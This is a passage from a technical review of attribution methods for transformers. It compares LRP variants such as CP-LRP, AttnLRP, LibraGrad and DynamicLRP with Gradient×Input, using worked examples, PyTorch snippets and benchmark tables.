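The constant $\epsilon$ is tiny, so the factor in brackets is close to zero and almost all the relevance disappears. If the variance is 1 and $\epsilon$ is 0.00001, about one part in 100,000 remains.

For $x = (3, 1)$ and $\epsilon = 0$, the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, so LayerNorm's first output is $y_1 = 1$. A small change to either input leaves $y_1$ at 1, because LayerNorm rescales the centered vector to the same length. Both derivatives are therefore 0, and Gradient×Input gives both inputs a score of 0 even though the output is 1. If we hold the standard deviation constant at 1, the function becomes $y_1 = x_1 - (x_1+x_2)/2$. The derivatives are then 0.5 and −0.5, and the scores are 1.5 and −0.5,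 which sum to the output of 1.

With more than two entries, the scores sum to zero but usually aren't zero individually. For $x = (3, 2, 1)$, the first output is 1.22, and Gradient×Input gives 0.61, −0.82 and 0.20. Holding the standard deviation constant gives 2.45, −0.82 and −0.41. The third score changes sign, so a user couldn't correct the Gradient×Input scores by multiplying them all by one scale factor at the end.

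The sum vanishes because it measures how fast the output would change if we scaled up the whole vector, and LayerNorm cancels any such scaling. In a vision transformer, relevance propagates backward through the linear classifier and then immediately through the final LayerNorm. Total relevance is therefore close to zero from the start, and whatever total reaches the input comes from earlier layers of the network that create or destroy relevance.

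### Detaching the two factors

The repair by Ali and colleagues is to treat the attention weights, and LayerNorm's factor $1/\sqrt{\epsilon+\mathrm{Var}[x]}$, as constants while computing the explanation. Both layers are then linear, and LRP's proportional rule applies. For the attention head it reads, separately for each entry of the vectors,

$$R(x_j) = \sum_i \frac{a_{ij}\,x_j}{\sum_k a_{ik}\,x_k}\,R(o_i).$$

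For LayerNorm, the constant factor cancels, leaving only the subtraction of the mean. The printed rule averages over the $N$ tokens of the sequence, but a standard LayerNorm averages over the $D$ entries of one token's vector, so $N$ should be $D$.

Nobody has to program these rules. On a linear layer, Gradient×Input and the proportional rule give the same result, so it is enough to stop gradients from flowing through the two factors. Deep learning libraries have a command for this, called `detach()` in PyTorch, which keeps a number's value but makes the backward pass treat it as a constant:

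```python
# attention
weights = scores.softmax(dim=-1).detach()
out = weights @ values

# LayerNorm, before the learned gain and bias
std = (x.var(dim=-1, keepdim=True, unbiased=False) + eps).sqrt().detach()
y = (x - x.mean(dim=-1, keepdim=True)) / std
```

The user then runs the model, computes the gradient of the class score with respect to the embeddings, multiplies it by the embeddings and sums the entries for each token. The prediction stays the same because only the backward pass has changed. The modified backward pass also requires less computation. On SST-2, an explanation took 0.012 seconds on average, compared with 0.017 for ordinary Gradient×Input.

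All other layers keep the rule implied by Gradient×Input, so conservation isn't perfect. Some relevance goes to biases, which belong to no token, and smooth activations such as GELU don't conserve it exactly. Still, the summed scores followed the class score closely on two trained models. With Gradient×Input, by contrast, the sum tended to fall as the class score rose on images of digits.

This adaptation is a **port with choices**. It uses the proportional rule of 2015, and the user chooses which factor in a product to treat as the fixed weight. The propositions explain why Gradient×Input fails without such a choice, but conservation alone can't determine this particular choice, as with the product of 3 and 4.

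### The precedent in recurrent networks

The argument for favouring the value vectors comes from LSTMs, recurrent networks that store information in memory cells. An LSTM multiplies a signal by a *gate*, a number between 0 and 1 that controls how much of the signal gets through. Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, proposed giving the signal all the relevance and the gate none. They reasoned that the forward pass already accounts for the gate's effect. If the gate is nearly closed, the product is small, so the proportional rule in the next layer sends it little relevance.

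Two years later, Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, added a mathematical justification. They approximate the relevance of the product by

$$\hat R(z_g, z_s) = \mathrm{sigm}(z_g)\,\tanh(z_s)\,c,$$

where $z_g$ and $z_s$ are the inputs to the gate and the signal and $c$ is a constant. They then look for the nearest point at which this is zero and make a first-order Taylor expansion there. The sigmoid is never zero, so the nearest zero is at $z_s = 0$ with the gate unchanged. Since the gate hasn't moved, its term in the expansion is zero, and all the relevance goes to the signal. The tanh makes this inexact, but without it the split is exact.

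The argument also applies quite well to attention. A softmax weight is also never zero, and the value vector enters the product without a tanh. But the conclusion depends on the convention of choosing the nearest zero as the reference point. A different reference point could assign some of the relevance to the gate.

Tests on LSTMs strongly favoured the signal-takes-all rule. The 2019 chapter compares it with Ding and colleagues' proportional split, a version of that split with absolute values, and an equal split. When the researchers removed words from film reviews in order of score, the signal-takes-all rule did about as well as occlusion, and the other three were close to random. They also trained 50 tiny LSTMs to add two numbers hidden in a longer sequence, where the right attribution is known. Under the signal-takes-all rule, the scores for the two numbers correlated almost perfectly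 with their values. The correlations were 0.29 and 0.51 under the equal split, and 0.01 and 0.10 under the proportional split. According to Arras and colleagues, LRP with the signal-takes-all rule was also one of the two best methods in a verb-agreement test in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement* (2018).

The signal-takes-all rule fails in one further experiment in the chapter. An agent moves left and right along a line and collects coins, which count only after it has picked up a moneybag. An LSTM learned to predict the final reward by remembering the moneybag and using that memory to open the gate to its coin counter. Because the moneybag acts through a gate, the rule gave it no relevance, although every coin's value depends on it. The equal and proportional splits, which had done badly on the other tests, did assign it relevance.

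### How the repairs performed

Ali and colleagues tested the two repairs on transformers, separately and together. Their *activation test* starts with a sentence made of placeholders for unknown words and restores the real tokens in order of their scores, highest first. The result is the area under the curve of the correct class's probability, so higher is better. They used seven text datasets, as well as a set of molecules (BACE) and handwritten digits (MNIST) cut into irregular patches, both of which they tested with Graphormer, a transformer for graphs.

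| Method | SST-2 | IMDB | Tweet emotions | BACE | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.664 | 0.673 | 0.516 | 0.624 | 0.324 |
| Rollout | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.554 | 0.653 | 0.358 |
| GAE | 0.821 | 0.872 | 0.675 | 0.675 | 0.426 |
| Gradient×Input | 0.847 | 0.920 | 0.652 | 0.646 | 0.942 |
| Attention repair only | 0.855 | 0.911 | 0.675 | 0.645 | 0.942 |
| LayerNorm repair only | 0.907 | 0.935 | 0.735 | 0.702 | 0.947 |
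| Both repairs | 0.908 | 0.939 | 0.750 | 0.707 | 0.948 |

Most of the improvement comes from holding normalization constant in LayerNorm. On SST-2, this raises the score by 0.060, while holding attention constant raises it by 0.008 and doing both raises it by 0.061. Averaged over all nine datasets, the gains are 0.049, 0.009 and 0.055. On IMDB and BACE, holding only attention constant makes the result slightly worse. This is surprising given how much the literature on explaining transformers has focused on attention.

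The attention repair appears more useful in a second test, which removes tokens in order of increasing absolute score and measures how much the model's outputs change, so lower is better. On SST-2, Gradient×Input scores 2.10, the attention repair alone 2.02, the LayerNorm repair alone 1.78, and both together 1.56. Adding the attention repair to the LayerNorm repair therefore lowers the result by 0.22.

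Even without repairs, Gradient×Input beats GAE on SST-2 in both tests. Poor conservation doesn't always change the ranking of tokens, which stays the same if every token loses the same fraction of its relevance. Gradient×Input may also lead in the activation test partly because its scores can be negative. GAE and rollout can't mark a word as evidence against the class, so under their rankings such a word may be restored early and lower the probability. The second test ignores signs, and the full method still beats GAE on it for all nine datasets, though only by 1.61 to 1.66 on BACE.

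These results come from modest models. The sentiment classifiers took their embeddings from a pretrained BERT, but the SST-2 model reached only 81.3% accuracy. The graph models had two layers. Errors in conservation have little chance to build up over so few blocks, so the results are weak evidence of how the method would perform on much deeper networks.

Ali and colleagues looked for bias in a public DistilBERT sentiment classifier by explaining the difference between its positive and negative scores. They found no consistent difference between male and female names. The names that pushed most towards "positive" included "lee", "barry" and "coen", and those that pushed most towards "negative" included "chan", "castro" and "saddam hussein". This is a quick way to find candidates for closer study, but determining whether the names themselves cause the shift would require a test that swaps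 them in the same sentence.

### What queries and keys lose

When the attention weights are held constant, no relevance reaches the queries or keys. In self-attention, every token also supplies a value vector, so it can still receive a score, but that score leaves out any effect the token had on the output by changing where other tokens attend.

The review sentence shows what this can mean. Suppose a class token reads only "thin", with a value of −4, "superb", with a value of 2, and "but", with a value of 0. Without "but", it attends equally to the other two words, and the output is −1. When "but" is present, the weights become 0.1 for "thin", 0.8 for "superb" and 0.1 for "but":

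| Token | Attention weight | Value | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| thin | 0.1 | −4 | −0.4 |
| but | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| superb | 0.8 | 2 | 1.6 |

The scores add up to exactly 1.2, the output. Yet removing "but" would lower the output by 2.2, even though its relevance is 0. The word "but" plays the same role as the moneybag.

The loss is greater in cross-attention, where some tokens supply only queries. If the words of a question attend to image patches, the patches receive all the relevance of the attention output. A word can then receive relevance only through the residual connection that carries its own vector past the attention step.

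It is an open question how often this matters in practice, because a network can also represent a modifier's effect in the token vectors themselves. In the 2017 LSTM study by Arras and colleagues, gates received no relevance, but the scores for "not" and "n't" still depended on context. In explanations of the class "very negative", these words counted against the class before "horrible" and in favour of it before "funny".

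In the activation test, adding the attention repair to the LayerNorm repair improved the score on all nine datasets. Discarding the path through the attention weights therefore worked better than treating it as Gradient×Input does, which counts its effect twice. The comparison doesn't show whether a different rule for that path would score higher than discarding it.

Later authors often call the method CP-LRP, for conservative propagation. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) points out that a softmax rule would have no effect in CP-LRP, because no relevance reaches the attention weights. *Playing the network backward* (2026) describes DAVE, a new method for vision transformers, as holding the same quantities fixed, unlike AttnLRP, which also propagates relevance through the softmax to the queries and keys.

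### LibraGrad

Newer transformers contain other products besides attention and LayerNorm. Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024), in *LibraGrad*, extended the repair to these with a general account of what goes wrong. They call a function *FullGrad-complete* if Gradient×Input for its inputs and its biases $b_i$ adds up to the output:

$$f(x) = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\,x + \sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial b_i}\,b_i .$$

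Any function that is linear plus a constant around the current input has this property, and so does any chain or sum of such functions. This covers convolutions, ReLUs, average pooling and residual connections, which helps explain why gradient methods worked on older image networks.

If two complete functions are multiplied to give $f$, the scores add up to $2f$. For example, if $f = x\cdot x$, Gradient×Input gives $x\cdot 2x = 2x^2$. If one is divided by the other, the scores add up to zero. The first result is the doubling that Chefer and colleagues proved for matrix products, and the second is essentially the collapse in LayerNorm.

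There are two ways to repair a product. If both factors are complete, we can multiply the gradient of one by $a$ and the other by $1-a$, so that both keep some credit. If only one is complete, we have to hold the other constant. LibraGrad uses these options as follows:

- In **attention**, only the value vectors pass gradients, because the softmax isn't complete.
- **LayerNorm** has its standard deviation held constant, as in the method of Ali and colleagues.
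- **GELU and SiLU** are activations of the form $x$ times a gate that depends on $x$, and the gate becomes a constant.
- **SwiGLU** layers multiply two parallel branches of the feed-forward layer. Each branch keeps half its gradient.

The third rule is the straight line through the origin that DecompX uses for activations.

Because LibraGrad only changes the gradients, it combines with any method that uses them. Mehri and colleagues tested it on 1,000 ImageNet images per model, masking the highest-scoring parts first. These are averages over seven families of image models, or six for GAE, which can't run on one of them. Higher is better, and a random order scores 25.4:

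| Method | Ordinary gradients | With LibraGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient×Input | 30.7 | 45.1 |
| HiResCAM | 34.2 | 50.6 |
| GAE | 48.7 | 51.5 |
| FullGrad+ | 40.6 | 64.2 |

FullGrad+ sums Gradient×Input maps from every layer and includes the biases. Mehri and colleagues conclude that transformers may not need specialized attribution methods once the gradients are balanced. The table only partly supports this. On the six models that GAE can handle, repaired Gradient×Input averages 44.1, which is below GAE with ordinary gradients. The large improvement comes from combining the repair with maps from many layers, and those maps rely on each patch token still describing its own part of the image.

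They also say that LibraGrad improves gradient methods universally, but their tables contain exceptions. On a set of medical X-rays, LibraGrad lowers the score of Gradient×Input from 25.5 to 21.6. On DeiT3, one of the seven model families, it lowers a Grad-CAM variant's segmentation score from 60.3 to 46.7.

To find out which repairs matter, they removed them one at a time from FullGrad+ on EVA2-S, a vision transformer with SwiGLU layers:

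| Repairs applied | Deletion score |
|---|---|
| All | 71.7 |
| All except activation gates | 71.6 |
| All except SwiGLU | 67.0 |
| All except attention | 65.2 |
| All except attention and LayerNorm | 61.2 |
| All except LayerNorm | 49.9 |
| None | 48.0 |

LayerNorm also matters most on a model that classifies photographs. The attention repair raises the score by 6.5 points if LayerNorm is also repaired, but otherwise lowers it by 11.3 points, a larger drop than its small losses on IMDB and BACE. The segmentation scores show no such reversal, so the interaction may depend on the test. LibraGrad also helped on MLP-Mixer, a network without attention.

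In the comparison, the rules of Ali and colleagues average 39.8, which is better than ordinary Gradient×Input but clearly below the 45.1 for Gradient×Input with LibraGrad. The gap with LibraGrad is hard to explain because, on a standard vision transformer, the two methods as published differ only in how they treat GELU, and the activation gates made almost no difference on EVA2-S. The implementations may differ in some other way.

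Mehri and colleagues also measured how far the sum of each method's scores was from the class score. On ViT-L, a larger version of ViT-Base, the average error was 13.6 for Gradient×Input and 29.5 for the rules of Ali and colleagues. On EVA2-S the error for those rules reached 1,233, probably because they don't correct the doubling in every SwiGLU layer. FullGrad with LibraGrad, which counts the biases, had an error of 0.0 on every model. Although the rules of Ali and colleagues were designed for conservation, they had larger errors than Gradient×Input on these networks. They still ranked the patches better on average.

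## Relevance propagation through the softmax

Holding the attention weights constant sends all of a head's relevance to the value vectors, so a word such as "but" gets no credit for changing where other tokens attend. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) also propagates relevance through the attention weights and the softmax to the queries and keys.

### The rules of AttnLRP

The rules start from a first-order Taylor expansion of each operation:

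$$f_j(x) = \sum_i J_{ji}\,x_i + \tilde b_j .$$

Here $J_{ji}$ is the derivative of output $j$ with respect to input $i$, and $\tilde b_j$ is the remainder after the linear terms, including the approximation error. Each input receives relevance in proportion to its term, and the rest goes to the bias $\tilde b_j$. If the derivatives are evaluated at the actual input, this is Gradient×Input written as a relevance rule.

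**Products.** Each factor gets half the relevance, as in Chefer and colleagues' method. Achtibat and colleagues supply an argument for this split by deriving it as a Shapley value with zero as the baseline. The product of 3 and 4 is zero until both factors are present, so whichever factor joins second adds 12 and the other adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives 6 each. For an attention head, the attention weight's relevance is

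$$R(a_{ij}) = \sum_p \frac{a_{ij}\,v_{jp}}{2\,o_{ip}}\,R(o_{ip}),$$

where $p$ runs over the entries of the vectors. The value entry $v_{jp}$ gets the same terms, summed over $i$ instead. The product of queries and keys follows the same rule. Unlike the proportional split of Ding and colleagues, an equal split doesn't depend on the scale of the factors. It had nevertheless done badly in most of the LSTM tests of 2019.

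**Softmax.** Let $z_j$ be one token's attention scores before the softmax (its logits), $a_j$ the resulting weights and $R'_j$ the relevance that arrives at each weight. Expanding the softmax around the actual logits gives

$$R_j = z_j\Big(R'_j - a_j\sum_k R'_k\Big).$$

In normalization layers, relevance passes unchanged through the division by the standard deviation. In practice, this is the same rule that Ali and colleagues get by holding the standard deviation constant. Achtibat and colleagues derive it by expanding around zero, because expanding around the actual input would assign almost all the relevance to the bias. They use a different reference point for the softmax. Because the Taylor framework allows both choices, it can't be used to decide which rules are right, and the support for them is largely experimental.

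Activation functions also pass relevance through unchanged, and linear layers use the proportional rule with a small $\varepsilon$ in the denominator. I would call AttnLRP a new rule because, although Bach and colleagues had already suggested Taylor approximations for difficult layers, the equal split and the softmax's bias each needed a separate justification.

An explanation takes one backward pass. Arras and colleagues showed in 2025 that ordinary automatic differentiation can do the work. The softmax rule is identical to Gradient×Input, so the softmax needs no change at all. For a product, it is enough to halve the gradient:

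```python
out = weights @ values
out = 0.5 * out + (0.5 * out).detach()
```

The value of `out` stays the same, but both factors receive half their usual gradient. This was 1.8 to 2 times as fast as the original AttnLRP software on BERT-base and about 1.5 to 1.6 times as fast on a one-billion-parameter Llama model. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses a similar one-pass formulation to explain forecasting models.

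AttnLRP's main computational demand is memory. Removing tokens one at a time takes one forward pass per token but needs little memory. On a machine with four 40 GB GPUs, Achtibat and colleagues could run token removal on a 70-billion-parameter model with 4,096 tokens of text, but AttnLRP ran out of memory.

### Where the missing relevance goes

Suppose a token attends to two others with logits 2 and 0, which give attention weights of 0.88 and 0.12. If the first weight receives relevance of 1 and the second receives none, the first logit receives $2\times(1-0.88) = 0.24$ and the second receives $0\times(0-0.12) = 0$, so 0.76 of the relevance is lost.

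Adding a constant to both logits leaves the attention weights as they were, but it changes the scores:

| Logits | Attention weights | Relevance of the logits | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0.88, 0.12 | 0.24, 0 | 0.24 |
| (3, 1) | 0.88, 0.12 | 0.36, −0.12 | 0.24 |
| (1, −1) | 0.88, 0.12 | 0.12, 0.12 | 0.24 |

The sum is always the same, but a constant that has no effect on the network determines whether the second token's logit counts as neutral, as evidence against the output or as evidence for it.

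Whether this affects the token scores depends on where the constant comes from. Suppose the query is 1 and the keys are 3 and 1, with a bias in the key projection contributing 1 to each key. The keys receive relevance of 0.18 and −0.06, half that of the logits. The key projection then passes back to the tokens only the share they contributed to each key, which is two thirds of the first and none of the second. The tokens therefore receive 0.12 and 0, the same as with keys of 2 and 0 and no bias. But if the constant comes from a component shared by all the token vectors, no bias absorbs its relevance, and the token scores change.

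The missing 0.76 goes to the softmax's bias term. Achtibat and colleagues justify this term by noting that a softmax over $N$ logits outputs $1/N$ even when every logit is zero, so part of each weight doesn't come from the input. With two logits, that part is 0.5, or 57% of the 0.88 weight. The rule assigns 76% of the relevance to the bias term because the term also includes the error from extending a tangent line from the actual logits to zero.

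The error grows when attention is sharply focused. With logits of 10 and 0, the first weight is 0.99995, and only 0.0005 of its relevance reaches the first logit. Yet setting that logit to zero would cut the weight to 0.5. In such a head, AttnLRP loses nearly all the relevance it sends through the attention weights and keeps only the half it sends to the value vectors.

Losing relevance at the softmax can also be appropriate. If every value vector were the same, changing the attention weights would not change the attention output. The relevance reaching the softmax output would then be proportional to the attention weights, and the rule would assign zero relevance to every logit.

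In the review sentence, "thin", "but" and "superb" had attention weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 and values of −4, 0 and 2, which gave an output of 1.2. AttnLRP assigns 0.6 to the values and 0.6 to the weights. With logits of 0, 0 and 2.08, which produce these weights, the softmax rule assigns 0.67 to the logit of "superb" and nothing to the others. The bias gets −0.07, so the logits can receive more relevance than the weights had, as here, or less. AttnLRP then splits the 0.67 equally between the class token's query and the key of "superb". If "but" altered either vector in an earlier block, it can receive some of this relevance, which it couldn't if the attention weights were treated as constants.

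Rules that force the softmax to conserve relevance have given poor results. If a logit of exactly zero receives relevance, the next step backward divides by zero plus a tiny $\varepsilon$, and the scores become extremely large. Achtibat and colleagues compared two conserving rules with their own rule on a LLaMA 2 model answering a question about Mount Everest. Their rule's scores stayed between −4 and 4, while those of the conserving rules reached $10^{15}$ and looked like random noise.

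### The original experiments

To measure faithfulness, Achtibat and colleagues removed input parts in both orders, highest scores first and lowest scores first, and took the area between the two curves of the model's output. They did this for 3,200 ImageNet images and for 4,000 texts from each of two sources. For question answering they used a localization test, which measured how often the highest-scoring token lay inside the correct answer in the passage. Higher is better in every column:

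| Method | ViT-B/16, ImageNet | LLaMA 2-7b, IMDB | LLaMA 2-7b, Wikipedia | Mixtral, questions | Flan-T5-XL, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.07 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Gradient×Input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Rollout | 1.31 | −0.64 | −3.49 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| GAE | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
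| CP-LRP | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| CP-LRP with the γ-rule | 6.06 | – | – | – | – |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

In one of the Mixtral examples, the question is which country Normandy is in. CP-LRP, Ali and colleagues' method, gave the highest score to "Normandy", while AttnLRP gave it to "France", the answer. When Achtibat and colleagues compared all the positively scored tokens with the answer, however, a perturbation method called AtMan did better than AttnLRP on Mixtral, with an overlap of 0.83 compared with 0.72.

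On images, nearly all the improvement comes from the γ-rule, an older variant of LRP for linear layers that gives extra weight to positive contributions. When a neuron's total is positive, the rule is

$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}+\gamma z_{ij}^+}{\sum_k (z_{kj}+\gamma z_{kj}^+)}\,R_j .$$

With $\gamma = 0.25$, the earlier contributions of 3 and −2.99 receive 4.9 and −3.9 instead of 300 and −299. This stabilization raised CP-LRP's score from 2.53 to 6.06, and switching to AttnLRP added only 0.13. The two methods were also close on two larger vision transformers (6.97 and 7.17 on one, 5.99 and 6.06 on the other). Achtibat and colleagues recommend skipping the softmax in vision transformers if efficiency matters. However, the γ-rule requires the user to tune $\gamma$ for each model.

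The language models contain other products besides attention. LLaMA 2 and Mixtral multiply two branches in each feed-forward layer, and Mixtral also multiplies the outputs of several expert layers by softmax weights. Achtibat and colleagues started from CP-LRP and switched to their own rules one layer type at a time:

| Rules | LLaMA 2, IMDB | LLaMA 2, Wikipedia | Mixtral | Flan-T5-XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
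| CP-LRP everywhere | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| AttnLRP in attention | 2.09 | 9.49 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| Also in feed-forward products | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.78 | – |
| Also in expert routing | – | – | 0.96 | – |

Attention accounts for roughly half of the improvement on LLaMA 2 and less than half on Mixtral. The rest comes from products elsewhere in the model. The feed-forward result agrees with what Mehri and colleagues found for SwiGLU layers.

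### A test on verb agreement

In February 2025, Arras and colleagues compared the two LRP methods with ALTI-Logit and plain gradients on about 29,000 examples of subject-verb agreement. Two of the researchers, Sebastian Lapuschkin and Wojciech Samek, had also worked on AttnLRP. They explained the difference between the logits of the singular and plural verb forms and checked how high each method ranked the verb's subject. A score of 1 means the subject always came first, and 0.5 is what a method would get if it always came second:

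| Method | BERT-base | BERT-large | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | – | – | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| CP-LRP | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| AttnLRP | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Gradient norm | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Gradient×Input | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
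| Random | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

AttnLRP outperforms CP-LRP on BERT and Llama but does worse on both GPT-2 models. Arras and colleagues say they can't yet explain this, since most components of the models are similar. The products in Llama's feed-forward layers may partly explain the difference, but AttnLRP also does better on BERT, whose feed-forward layers have no such products.

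The result also depends on the evaluation measure. Arras and colleagues tried one that requires a positive score for the subject and a zero or negative score for every other word. Neither of the LRP methods nor ALTI-Logit beat chance on this measure for any model. They conclude that the requirement is wrong, which seems right to me, because other words can also help to indicate that a verb should be plural.

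### Leave-one-out as the yardstick

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, from October 2025, argues against both of AttnLRP's attention rules. Its objection to the product rule uses three numbers, $x_1=2$, $x_2=3$ and $x_3=4$, whose product is 24. The equal split gives different answers depending on which multiplication the network does first:

| Order of multiplication | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
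|---|---|---|---|
| $(x_1x_2)\,x_3$ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| $x_1\,(x_2x_3)$ | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Leave-one-out, either order | 24 | 24 | 24 |

The two networks compute the same function, so a method that explains the function should give them the same attributions, a requirement called *implementation invariance*. The example also weakens the Shapley argument for the equal split. Each of the three factors in the whole product has a Shapley value of 8, but applying the split twice in a row doesn't produce those values.

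To test this on a trained network, the researchers removed the softmax from a one-layer attention model for handwritten digits. Without it, the model can multiply queries, keys and values in either order. Integrated gradients and leave-one-out each gave identical scores for the two orders, while AttnLRP's scores had a correlation of 0.79 between them. With leave-one-out as the reference, AttnLRP's correlation was 0.07 for one order and −0.07 for the other. Integrated gradients did worse, at −0.37, so a method can pass the invariance test and still give a poor explanation.

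A standard transformer can't reorder these products because it applies the softmax between them. The result is therefore evidence that the equal split is partly arbitrary, but it doesn't show how large the errors are in models that people use.

One objection to the softmax rule is that equal logits produce equal attention by default, so LRP spreads relevance evenly over tokens that may not matter. This objection doesn't fit AttnLRP very well when the logits are zero, because the rule gives a zero logit no relevance and assigns the default attention to the bias. A second objection, which I find more convincing, is that a first-order approximation can't predict the effect of removing a token altogether. The example with logits of 10 and 0 illustrates this.

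The main experiment used BERT-base classifiers for two sets of film reviews. The researchers computed the correlation of each method's scores with leave-one-out scores for the predicted logit. They also measured the area between the two removal curves (higher is better):

| Method | Correlation, SST | Area, SST | Correlation, IMDB | Area, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
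| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| Rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

On SST, CP-LRP agrees with leave-one-out far better than AttnLRP does, but on IMDB the difference is negligible. Both LRP methods score more than twice as high as leave-one-out in the removal test on IMDB, although their correlation with it is only about 0.25. This low agreement may not be a fault, because long reviews are repetitive and leave-one-out misses redundant words.

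The researchers also replaced AttnLRP's attention rules with constant attention in only some layers. The correlation improved most in the middle and later layers, with peaks around layers 6 and 10 on SST, while AttnLRP's rules could be more helpful in earlier layers. The researchers suggest a rule that treats a whole attention block as a single unit, but leave developing it to others.

In the two comparisons on BERT-base, AttnLRP is better at finding a verb's subject, but CP-LRP is closer to leave-one-out on SST. The choice between them therefore seems to depend on the task and the evaluation metric as well as the model.

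It is also unclear how much of the difference comes from the softmax. Under AttnLRP, the value vectors get only half of a head's relevance. A word whose influence passes through the value vectors of two attention layers keeps a quarter of the relevance it would have under CP-LRP, so AttnLRP favours information that travels along the residual connections. Switching from CP-LRP to AttnLRP both changes this balance and opens the path through the softmax. A method that gives the value vectors half of the relevance and discards the rest would separate the two effects, but none of these comparisons includes one.

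Users of AttnLRP seem willing to accept the lost relevance. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), which analyses language models' errors on realistic benchmarks, notes that AttnLRP relaxes conservation but chooses it for its faithfulness. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) also adopts AttnLRP's rules, but describes relevance as neither created nor destroyed on its way to the input, which isn't true with the softmax rule.

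### Relevance for positions

A rule that conserves relevance in every block can still lose some at the start of the network. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) calls positional attribution the "missing ingredient" in explaining transformers. BERT and the vision transformer add a position vector to each token's embedding, so the first block receives the sum of the two. Suppose one entry of that sum is 4, with 3 from the word and 1 from its position, and has relevance 2. The proportional rule gives 1.5 to the word and 0.5 to the position. Multiplying the gradient by the word embedding alone recovers the 1.5 but omits the 0.5.

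For these models, the existing formulas already give the position's share, which only needs to be reported. Llama and many other recent language models are harder because they use rotary encodings, which rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. The rotation is a fixed linear operation, so LRP passes all the relevance to the token and none to the position. If the attention weights are treated as constants, no relevance reaches the rotation at all. Giving the position a score in these models requires a further rule for dividing relevance between a vector and its rotation.

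### Rules for tensor operations

AttnLRP's software needs a modified copy of each model, in which the attention, linear and normalization layers call the relevance rules, so each new architecture requires new code. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) instead defines the rules for single tensor operations such as addition, multiplication and reshaping. Its system, DynamicLRP, has rules for 47 operations and follows the graph that PyTorch records for computing gradients.

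PyTorch's autograd graph doesn't store every value LRP needs. For $c = a + b$, both derivatives are 1, so PyTorch doesn't store $a$ and $b$, but LRP needs them to divide the relevance of $c$. DynamicLRP leaves a placeholder, called a promise, and continues towards the input until it finds a stored value. It then uses that value to recompute $a$ and $b$, divides the relevance, and propagates the shares along the path it has already covered. This happens throughout a transformer because every residual connection is an addition. For ViT-B/16, the graph has 779 operations and DynamicLRP creates 224 promises.

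Lee and Millan Arias checked 15 models, including the audio transformer Whisper and Mamba, a language model that doesn't use attention. Their rules covered 31,440 of 31,465 operations (99.92%) without model-specific code. On 1,000 images with ViT-B/16, DynamicLRP matched AttnLRP's area between the removal curves (1.46 for both). It was faster, processing 9.7 images per second compared with 6.0, but used more memory, 1.6 GB compared with 0.96 GB.

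DynamicLRP largely removes the need to write software for each architecture, but not the need to choose rules. Its coverage figure counts operations that have a rule, whether or not the rule is a good one. For addition, Lee and Millan Arias propose dividing relevance in proportion to absolute values. If 3 and −1 add up to 2, the shares are 1.5 and 0.5, so the branch that lowers the output appears to support it. Bach and colleagues pointed out this fault in 2015.

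The image test also depended on manual settings. Lee and Millan Arias set $\gamma$ to 130 for the patch-embedding convolution, instead of the 0.25 that Achtibat and colleagues used, and skipped the softmax. The matching scores are therefore not evidence for or against the softmax rule.

Some of the 47 operations are not elementary, including complete attention and LayerNorm operations, which PyTorch can run as single steps. A general rule for division can't hold LayerNorm's standard deviation constant, because it doesn't distinguish divisions that belong to a normalization from other divisions. Working from the recorded graph also brings back the problem with three factors, because two programs that compute the same model may group their multiplications differently, and the equal split would then give them different explanations.

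## Attribution to heads, neurons and features inside the model

Gradient×Input and LRP can score any intermediate activation as well as the inputs, because they need only a number that the network computes with and a way to pass the output score back to it. Voita and colleagues used this to rank attention heads by relevance. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the procedures a trained network follows, now score heads, single neurons and learned features with much the same mathematics.

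### Activation patching and its gradient approximation

Researchers can check attribution scores for internal components with *activation patching*, which replaces one internal activation and measures the change in the output. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists other names for it, including causal tracing and interchange intervention.

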